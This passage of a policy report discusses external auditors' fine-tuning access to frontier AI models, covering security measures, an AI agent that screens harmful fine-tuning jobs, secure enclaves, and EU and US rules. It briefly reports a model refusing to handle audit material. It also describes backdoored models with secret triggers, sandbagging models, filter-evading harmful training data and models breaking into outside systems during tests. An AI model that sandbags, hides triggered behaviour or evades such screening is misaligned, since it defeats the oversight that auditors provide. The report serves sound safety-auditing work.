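| Expiry and deletion | Misuse, stolen weights |

**Vetting and contracts.** Charnock and colleagues give the example of a malicious evaluator who uses a helpful-only model to carry out a cyberattack. Screening staff before they get access makes this less likely. Confidentiality agreements mainly address leaks, which can be accidental. An auditor who works for several companies may unintentionally carry technical knowledge from one to another. Tlaie and Farrell recommend penalties for breaches and training that includes simulated leaks, but warn that these rules must not weaken protection for whistleblowers. The contract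 should also settle what the auditor may publish. When METR reviewed OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, OpenAI had to approve METR's account before it was published.

**Review of training data.** For a vetted auditor, the reviewer should check whether the data matches the agreed plan. A thousand questions about viruses would be expected in a biology audit but suspicious in an audit of political bias. This review still requires someone to see the data, which creates a privacy problem for the auditor.

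**Isolated training.** The training system should be separate from the one that serves customers. If the auditor is testing hacking ability, the tuned copy also needs a sealed environment, so that its commands can't reach real computers. Tlaie and Farrell suggest limiting how fast data can leave. At one byte per weight, a model with a trillion weights is a terabyte, and copying it at 10 megabits per second would take about nine days. Copying the text of 10,000 long answers, at about 4 kilobytes each, would take half a minute. An adapter of a few dozen megabytes could be copied just as quickly, but it is of little use without the original weights.

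The developer can keep tuned copies on its own servers, so that the auditor sends prompts and receives answers but never holds the weights. This makes stealing the weights much harder, but someone with a stolen login could still misuse the copy. Tlaie and Farrell describe several ordinary ways to lose a login, such as falling for a fake email or storing a password carelessly. The developer can limit the damage by accepting connections only from registered machines. The developer's own staff shouldn't all have access either. Charnock and colleagues recommend dividing duties, which could mean that nobody can both create a dangerous copy and export it.

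**Restricted outputs.** An auditor needs to read full answers to find out why a model failed, but doesn't need to keep copies of them all. The developer could let named staff read dangerous answers inside a secure system and export only scores and approved extracts. It could also withhold token probabilities when a test doesn't need them, because they can reveal details of the model's design.

**Logs.** An audit trail records who connected, when, and what they did. It can also include a cryptographic hash of the model, a short code calculated from its weights that changes if anyone alters them. The auditor can use this to check that the developer hasn't swapped the model partway through. Storing every prompt would reveal the auditor's tests, so the log should store hashes of the prompts instead. In a dispute, the auditor can reveal a prompt and show that its hash matches the one in the log.

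**Testing after training.** Auditors may deliberately train a model to fail safety tests, so the developer should use the test results to decide how tightly to guard the fine-tuned copy. A model can pass these tests and still be unsafe. Qi and colleagues built one that gave harmful answers to 4.2% of test requests without a secret trigger and 63.3% of those with it.

Auditors' accounts should close automatically on an agreed date. The developer should then delete the fine-tuned copies of the model, including every saved checkpoint. Because deletion makes the test harder to repeat, the auditor can keep an encrypted copy of the training data and settings, and the developer can keep the original model.

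*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) reaches similar conclusions from workshops and consultations with 39 experts. Google supported the project. The paper's seven categories of risk include model theft, stolen credentials and access that outlasts the audit. It recommends that developers "assume breach", that is, plan as if an intruder is already inside the system. It also divides responsibility for safeguards between the developer and the auditor, whose computers may hold dangerous data and findings.

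### Can an AI agent screen fine-tuning jobs?

An AI agent can catch about half of harmful fine-tuning jobs with few false alarms. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) gave Claude Sonnet 4 access to the training data, the original model and the tuned copy. The agent could question both models, run tests and write code before giving the job a risk score from 0 to 10.

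The researchers tested the agent on eight harmful jobs and five harmless ones, all run through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Each harmful dataset had passed ordinary content filters. The agent audited each job 20 times, and the researchers set the threshold so that 1% of the audits of harmless jobs raised a false alarm.

| What the agent could do | Harmful jobs detected at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|
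| Question the two models | 1.4% |
| Run a standard test of harmful requests | 19.4% |
| Read the training data | 23.1% |
| Read the data, question the models and adapt the test to the data | 47.7% |
| Use every tool | 56.2% |

The agent needed both the data and the models because some tuned copies misbehaved only when given a particular kind of prompt. It could find clues to that kind of prompt in the training data, then try such prompts on both models. If only the tuned copy gave harmful answers, that was good evidence that the training had caused the problem.

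More tools didn't always help. With no false alarms allowed, the agent with every tool caught only 6.2% of harmful jobs. Running ten separate audits and having another agent review them worked better. With access only to the data and models, this method caught 49.4% of harmful jobs with no false alarms, while a single agent with the same access caught 5.6%.

The false-alarm rates come from only 100 audits of five harmless jobs, so a rate of 1% means one mistaken audit. A commercial service would handle far more varied data. Even if the 1% rate held, a service with 10,000 jobs, ten of them harmful, would catch five or six of the harmful ones and wrongly flag about 100 customers.

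The agent did worst when the harmful training data looked completely innocent. It also struggled with harmless jobs that had slightly weakened a model's refusals. One harmless Kashmiri-language dataset produced a model that sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, though its answers weren't very useful. The researchers counted a high risk score for such a job as a false alarm, even though the agent had found a real fault, so the line between correct detections and mistakes is less clear than it appears from the percentages.

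For vetted auditors, the agent would be more useful for helping the developer review a job than for deciding whether to allow it. It should give a high score to an honest test of dangerous ability, because the tuned copy is dangerous. The developer could instead ask it whether the data and the copy's behaviour match the agreed plan, although the study did not test that. Safety training can also hinder the agent. Egler and colleagues chose Sonnet 4 partly because safeguards on the stronger Claude Opus 4 made it refuse to handle some of the material.

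### The auditor's need for privacy

Auditors need to hide their test questions from the developer. If the developer trained a model on them, even by accident, the model's later scores would mean little. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in the training data of about half of 31 models.

Auditors reveal even more through fine-tuning than through ordinary testing, because they also supply training examples, often with correct answers. Some of this material may be dangerous in itself or sensitive for national security.

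Bucknall and colleagues describe the conflict using sets. Let *P* be the information each side wants to keep private and *R* the information it requires from the other. With subscripts *D* for the developer and *A* for the auditor, there is a mutual privacy problem when both of these overlaps contain something:

$$P_D \cap R_A \neq \varnothing \qquad\qquad P_A \cap R_D \neq \varnothing$$

Fine-tuning access meets both conditions. The auditor needs details of the training algorithm, which the developer may regard as a trade secret, and the developer wants to review training data that the auditor wants to keep private.

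Some developers promise not to keep customers' data, but Bucknall and colleagues point out that outsiders may be unable to verify this. For this reason, the creators of the ARC-AGI reasoning test ran OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set of questions and held back their fully private set.

There is a case for telling developers more about auditors' methods. After the organisation now called METR tested an Anthropic model, Anthropic said it could have helped the testers find more if it had known their approach. Bucknall and colleagues accept that developers often know best how to test their own models, but argue that developers could give auditors more information and access instead. Auditors would then spend some time rediscovering what the developer already knows, but that seems worthwhile to keep them independent, especially if they can share their methods after the final test.

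A trusted third party could see both sides' material and report only what each needs to know. This requires no new technology, but developers would have to give up some control over the evaluation. Cryptography might eventually make the third party unnecessary. Homomorphic encryption, for example, lets a computer process data without decrypting it, but Tlaie and Farrell consider it far from ready for large language models.

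### What secure enclaves can do

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner shouldn't be able to read. The chip encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory with a temporary key, which it destroys when the enclave shuts down. The chip also produces a signed hash of the software inside, so outsiders can check what is running before they send anything.

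Trask and colleagues describe how a developer and an auditor can share an enclave:

1. One side starts the enclave. This gives it the power to shut the enclave down, but no other special powers.
2. Both sides check the signed hash against the software they expect.
3. The developer uploads the model and the auditor uploads the test, along with any code needed to run them.
4. Each side reviews the other's code. Either can hide trade secrets in its code if the hidden parts use only approved operations that can't send data out.
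5. Once both approve, the enclave runs the test and releases the agreed results.

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, used only public material in a 2024 trial with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. The model was GPT-2, released in 2019, and the test had five questions. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the trial helped identify missing features but had no real secrets to protect.

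In August 2026, Isaac, Messing and Lum announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that outside groups had tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in an enclave. This was the first use of an enclave to protect secrets on both sides. AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, used unreleased prompts from the industry group MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own. According to Google's announcement, the testers couldn't see the model's weights and Google couldn't see their prompts.

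The technical report by Trask and colleagues shows that this protection still depended on trust. Google could not rewrite all its code using public software in time, so outsiders could not inspect or automatically check every part. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Outsiders also could not rebuild the enclave's operating system and confirm that its hash matched.

Google's several roles weakened the protection further. An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud company and the chip maker don't collude against them. In this pilot, Google owned the model, ran the cloud and provided the service that signed and verified the hash, so the testers were relying partly on the company whose model they were testing. A pilot on another company's cloud, with an independent verification service, would be stronger evidence.

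The pilot ran prompts on a single Nvidia chip with 80 gigabytes of memory and did no training. Fine-tuning needs more memory because the chip must also hold gradients and other values for each weight it trains. A common method of full fine-tuning needs about 16 bytes per weight, so the pilot's chip could train a model of up to about 5 billion weights. Training an adapter takes far less memory, but the original weights still have to fit. The largest models require many chips, and Trask and colleagues list secure clusters as future work. *Attestable Audits* (2025) notes that researchers keep discovering new attacks on enclaves, so auditors have to check that the software is up to date.

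If enclaves can be made to work for training, they would suit audits well. The tuned copy could stay inside and disappear when the enclave shut down, which would solve both custody and deletion. But the developer couldn't see the training data to check it for misuse. A screening agent could instead check the data inside the enclave and release only its verdict. No published pilot appears to have tried this, and current agents would miss many harmful jobs.

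### What on-site work can do

Working at the developer's offices protects the model better than remote access because the weights never have to leave the building and the auditor can read sensitive documents in a supervised room. Charnock and colleagues also suggest escorting visitors and banning wireless connections from outside devices. Tlaie and Farrell prefer on-site evaluation for these reasons, but think it is hard to require now because no international body oversees AI as the International Atomic Energy Agency oversees nuclear power. Governments may also suspect foreign inspectors of spying, but voluntary visits are possible in the meantime.

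On-site work does little for the auditor's privacy, because the developer can still record any data the auditor uses on the developer's machines. The auditor could keep the answer key on their own computer, but the prompts and training examples would have to enter the developer's system. Keeping those private would require an enclave on site as well, or a third party that both sides trust to run the machines.

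## How much fine-tuning access do auditors get, and what do the rules require?

External auditors get almost no fine-tuning access to the leading closed models. No public account appears to describe an outside body fine-tuning one of them before release, and no rule in Europe or the United States clearly requires developers to allow it. The most auditors can usually do is prompt a helpful-only model and read its reasoning. Public services for fine-tuning closed models are also shrinking.

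### What outside testers received

The most detailed comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), which covers models from eight developers and relies partly on their survey answers. The table shows the deepest access and the longest test period that any outside tester had before release.

| Model | Deepest access | Longest test period |
|---|---|---|
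| OpenAI's GPT-5 | Helpful-only or base model, without filters | 2–3 weeks |
| xAI's Grok-4 | Helpful-only or base model, without filters | Over 5 weeks |
| Z.ai's GLM-4.6 | Helpful-only or base model, without filters | Not given |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | Ordinary model, without filters | 3–5 weeks |
| Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Early version of the model | A week or less |

The time for Sonnet 4.5 comes from Charnock and colleagues, who report how long Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had access to it. The comparison lists no outside testing for Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba.

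None of the entries includes fine-tuning. However, according to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic gave the UK government's institute and its US counterpart several versions of the classifiers that filter harmful prompts and answers, with details of their design and known weaknesses. A general refusal to share sensitive material therefore can't fully explain why auditors don't get to fine-tune.

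There is less public information about 2026. METR tested Claude Mythos 5 and later the 5.1 models, and Anthropic reports that METR's findings agreed with its own view that the models remained well below its engineers at AI research. But developers still decide whether to allow testing before release. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic declined to let the UK institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release.

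### What a helpful-only model can replace

With a helpful-only model, auditors can ask dangerous questions and get real attempts at an answer without collecting harmful examples or doing their own anti-refusal training. The results may also be more accurate, since the auditors' anti-refusal training in the UK auditing game lowered most test scores.

A helpful-only model is much less useful for the other purposes of fine-tuning. The sandbagging models in that game gave wrong answers instead of refusing, so a model that never refuses could sandbag just as well. An auditor who gets only this model can't train it further on biology or hacking, the way OpenAI trained gpt-oss. The auditor also can't find out how many examples it takes to remove the released model's refusals, because the helpful-only version doesn't refuse.

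The auditor also has to trust the developer to have made the helpful-only model well. The developer can either leave out refusal training or train the refusals away afterwards, but the second method may damage other abilities. A simple check is to run the helpful-only and standard versions on harmless mathematics or programming questions. If the helpful-only version does worse, its scores on dangerous tasks are probably too low as well.

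### Which closed models can the public fine-tune?

An auditor without special access could once have used the same fine-tuning service as any other customer. OpenAI is closing its service in stages:

- On 7 May 2026, it stopped accepting organisations that had never fine-tuned a model.
- On 2 July, it stopped new training for organisations that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days.
- On 6 January 2027, it will stop new training for everyone else.

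GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 will shut down on 14 January, along with their fine-tuned versions. An auditor who fine-tunes a copy of GPT-4.1 on the last permitted day will have eight days to test it.

| Closed model | Method | Who can still train it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | Supervised | Recent OpenAI customers, until 6 January 2027 |
| OpenAI's o4-mini | Reinforcement | Probably nobody |
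| Some version of Gemini, through Google's Vertex AI | Not specified | Business customers |
| Some version of Claude, through Amazon Bedrock | Not specified | Business customers |

The first two rows come from a customer's account in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, which also says o4-mini was due to shut down in 2026. OpenAI's November list of upcoming shutdowns no longer includes o4-mini, so OpenAI has probably shut it down already. The other two rows come from a blog post by Tessl, a software company, and are weak evidence that anyone can tune the newest Gemini or Claude models.

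The models that OpenAI lets users fine-tune are far behind its best. The current version of GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and by November 2026 OpenAI was directing users to GPT-6 Luna. Results from GPT-4.1 may still show how a method works, but they are poor evidence of what GPT-6 Luna can do.

Independent researchers have relied heavily on this service, using it to remove GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals, to train GPT-4.1 to admit secret aims and to test whether an AI agent could spot harmful training jobs. After January, outsiders will need OpenAI's agreement to run such experiments on its closed models.

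The closure also removes one argument for giving auditors this access. Charnock and colleagues note that the AI Evaluator Forum, which publishes a standard for outside testing, recommends fine-tuning access for models that users can fine-tune. OpenAI's closed models will soon fall outside that recommendation. The arguments based on sandbagging and stolen weights remain, because neither depends on a public fine-tuning service.

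### What the EU Code requires

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for developers of the most advanced general-purpose models. The Code of Practice, published in 2025, is a voluntary way to meet them. Its *Safety & Security Chapter* requires companies that sign to have independent external evaluators test these models. They are exempt from this requirement if the model is about as safe as one already assessed, or if they searched early and found no qualified evaluators.

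Charnock and colleagues say the Code calls for "appropriate" access. Under the Code's text, evaluators are to get "adequate access" for their tests, including, "as appropriate", activations, gradients, raw outputs, reasoning traces and the model version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model if one exists. The list does not include fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning does appear elsewhere in the chapter. Appendix 3.2 requires testers to bring out a model's abilities with state-of-the-art techniques, such as fine-tuning, that reduce the risk of sandbagging. Testers must also at least match what relevant attackers could do to bring out those abilities. Under Appendix 3.3, companies should test their safeguards against pressure such as fine-tuning attacks.

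There is a good argument that these passages together entitle some external evaluators to fine-tune. Appendix 3.5 requires external evaluators to follow all of Appendix 3 in their evaluations, and they can't match an attacker who fine-tunes if they may only send prompts. The argument is strongest for open-weight models, which any attacker can fine-tune.

A developer could reply that fine-tuning is only an example, that the list of access leaves it out, and that its own staff can do the training. The Code also lets companies consider security risks when they grant deeper access. This reply is plausible for a closed model with no tuning service. Nobody appears to have tested either reading in a formal case.

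The Code's rules on time are clearer. Evaluators must have enough time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests, and the Code gives "at least 20 business days" as appropriate for most risks and methods. Charnock and colleagues treat this as a requirement, but the Code introduces the figure with "for example". Evaluators had a week or less for Sonnet 4.5, at most a quarter of that period. Those tests took place in September 2025, almost a year before the Commission could enforce the AI Act's rules.

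The Code also requires companies to give independent evaluators free access after release to the most capable version on the market, its reasoning traces and the version with the fewest safeguards. Companies can't normally delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. This part of the Code doesn't mention fine-tuning either, although a company may choose to provide access by publishing the weights.

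The company must tell the EU's AI Office, which supervises these models, what access outsiders received and how testers brought out the model's abilities. Officials should therefore be able to tell when an external evaluation used only prompting, even if the public can't.

### The three access levels

Charnock and colleagues designed their levels to make the word "appropriate" more concrete. Under the Code's glossary, it can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, and the researchers match one level to each meaning. Each level includes everything in the one before it.

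| | AL1: best practice | AL2: state of the art | AL3: more innovative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Prompting, training checkpoints, helpful-only version, reasoning traces, filters on or off | Fine-tuning on the auditor's data, sampling controls, token probabilities, filter responses | Custom losses, activations, gradients, direct access to filters |
| Information | Broad topics in the training data, system prompt, list of safeguards, statements about internal results | Settings used to run the model, detailed internal test methods | Breakdown of the training data, full internal reports |
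| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

By this standard, several well-known audits fell short of even AL1. GPT-5's outside testers had a helpful-only or base model but no more than three weeks (15 business days), and Sonnet 4.5's testers had even less time. Charnock and colleagues write that no leading company appears to have given outsiders more than 20 business days. But xAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had allowed more than five weeks for Grok-4, though it did not name the testers.

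Charnock and colleagues' claim that AL2 is already the state of the art should also be treated with caution, because it rests partly on the supervised fine-tuning that OpenAI offered publicly to customers in 2023. That service shows that a developer can provide fine-tuning through a remote interface, but not that developers have let auditors fine-tune their best models before release.

None of the access levels lists reinforcement fine-tuning separately. AL2 includes fine-tuning "on custom data" and AL3 adds a custom loss function, but neither clearly covers training with a grader. A developer could therefore claim to provide AL2 while offering only supervised fine-tuning, which would leave auditors without a way to fine-tune on tasks that have no good demonstrations.

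Reinforcement fine-tuning would fit best as a separate item in AL2. The service only has to return the model's answers and accept scores for them, so it doesn't need to reveal activations or gradients.

The time allowed at AL2 may also be too short. Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators typically need more time to use deeper access, but their minimum for AL2 is the same as for AL1. In the UK auditing game, 80 person-hours proved too few for the phase that included training. Two people working full time would reach 80 hours in one week and 320 hours in twenty business days, but they would need some of that time to prepare data, wait for training jobs and repeat any that failed.

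### Who enforces the European rules?

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents under Article 91 of the AI Act, evaluate a model and obtain access to it under Article 92, and order a company to make changes under Article 93. Gao (2026) lists these powers in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that fines can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

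Article 92 could give European officials a way to fine-tune a closed model, but it gives private auditors no such right. The EU's AI Office also has few staff for this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 people just before the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The experts who led drafting of the Code's safety chapter had called for 100 people in the office's AI safety unit.

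The AI Office began enforcement by sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of the most advanced models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, considers it new for the Commission to mention a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents. There is no public sign so far that the Commission has penalised a developer for giving auditors too little access.

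### What the White House accord leaves open

In the United States, six companies have promised to hire outside auditors, but press reports don't mention any terms of access. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI, on 29 September 2026. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), each company should set up controls on its models, an internal team to check them, an external auditor to assess whether they work, and a board committee to oversee everyone involved.

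An auditor could do much of this job without access to a model, for example by reading incident logs and checking that staff respond to alarms. These checks would be useful because several of the signatories' models have broken into outside systems during tests. But safety training is also a control, and an auditor who wants to know how easily someone could remove it has to fine-tune the model, or at least examine the developer's own fine-tuning tests.

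The companies agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December and aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that these pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. An auditor hired on the last day would have about 20 working days before the end of January, some of them spent on contracts and security checks. A first report by then could include little fine-tuning.

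The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. They could use those meetings to settle what an auditor may do with a model, including how much fine-tuning to allow.

### Why developers limit access, and how convincing the reasons are

Security is the most serious reason against giving auditors fine-tuning access. Charnock and colleagues accept that an auditor who can fine-tune a model will learn about its harmful abilities and ways around its safeguards, and that this knowledge could help attackers if it leaked. A leak could also embarrass the company. Their main reply is that the developer can keep the weights on its own servers and use legal and physical safeguards.

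That addresses the risk of stolen weights better than the risk of leaked findings, since an auditor can take findings away without taking the weights. Still, OpenAI sold fine-tuning to ordinary customers for years. A vetted auditor under contract seems to pose no greater risk than those customers did, except that the auditor would want a newer model and unfiltered training data. Those differences justify stricter safeguards, but not a blanket refusal.

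Staff time is another constraint. Company staff must build the interface, supervise its use and answer the auditor's questions, and Charnock and colleagues say that companies may lack people with the right experience. They suggest common standards to shorten negotiations and a single staff member to coordinate each audit. These measures wouldn't provide a secure training system, but developers already fine-tune their own models, so much of the missing work is in letting outsiders use those systems safely. A smaller step is to let auditors review the developer's own fine-tuning and request changes, as METR did with gpt-oss.

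Developers also worry about release schedules, because twenty business days of testing can delay a launch and the model may change in the meantime. Auditors can avoid some of this delay by starting with early checkpoints, which OpenAI gave GPT-5's testers along with the final candidates. An auditor with fine-tuning access could use an early checkpoint to prepare the training data, fix the grader and find settings that work, then repeat only the most informative runs on the final model.

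Charnock and colleagues add that the benefits of wider access may outweigh the drawbacks, since companies often accept outside assessments that no law requires. This argument is weak because companies have mostly volunteered for short, prompt-based tests, which demand little of them and rarely threaten a launch. Their willingness to accept those tests is almost no evidence of whether they would find fine-tuning access worthwhile.
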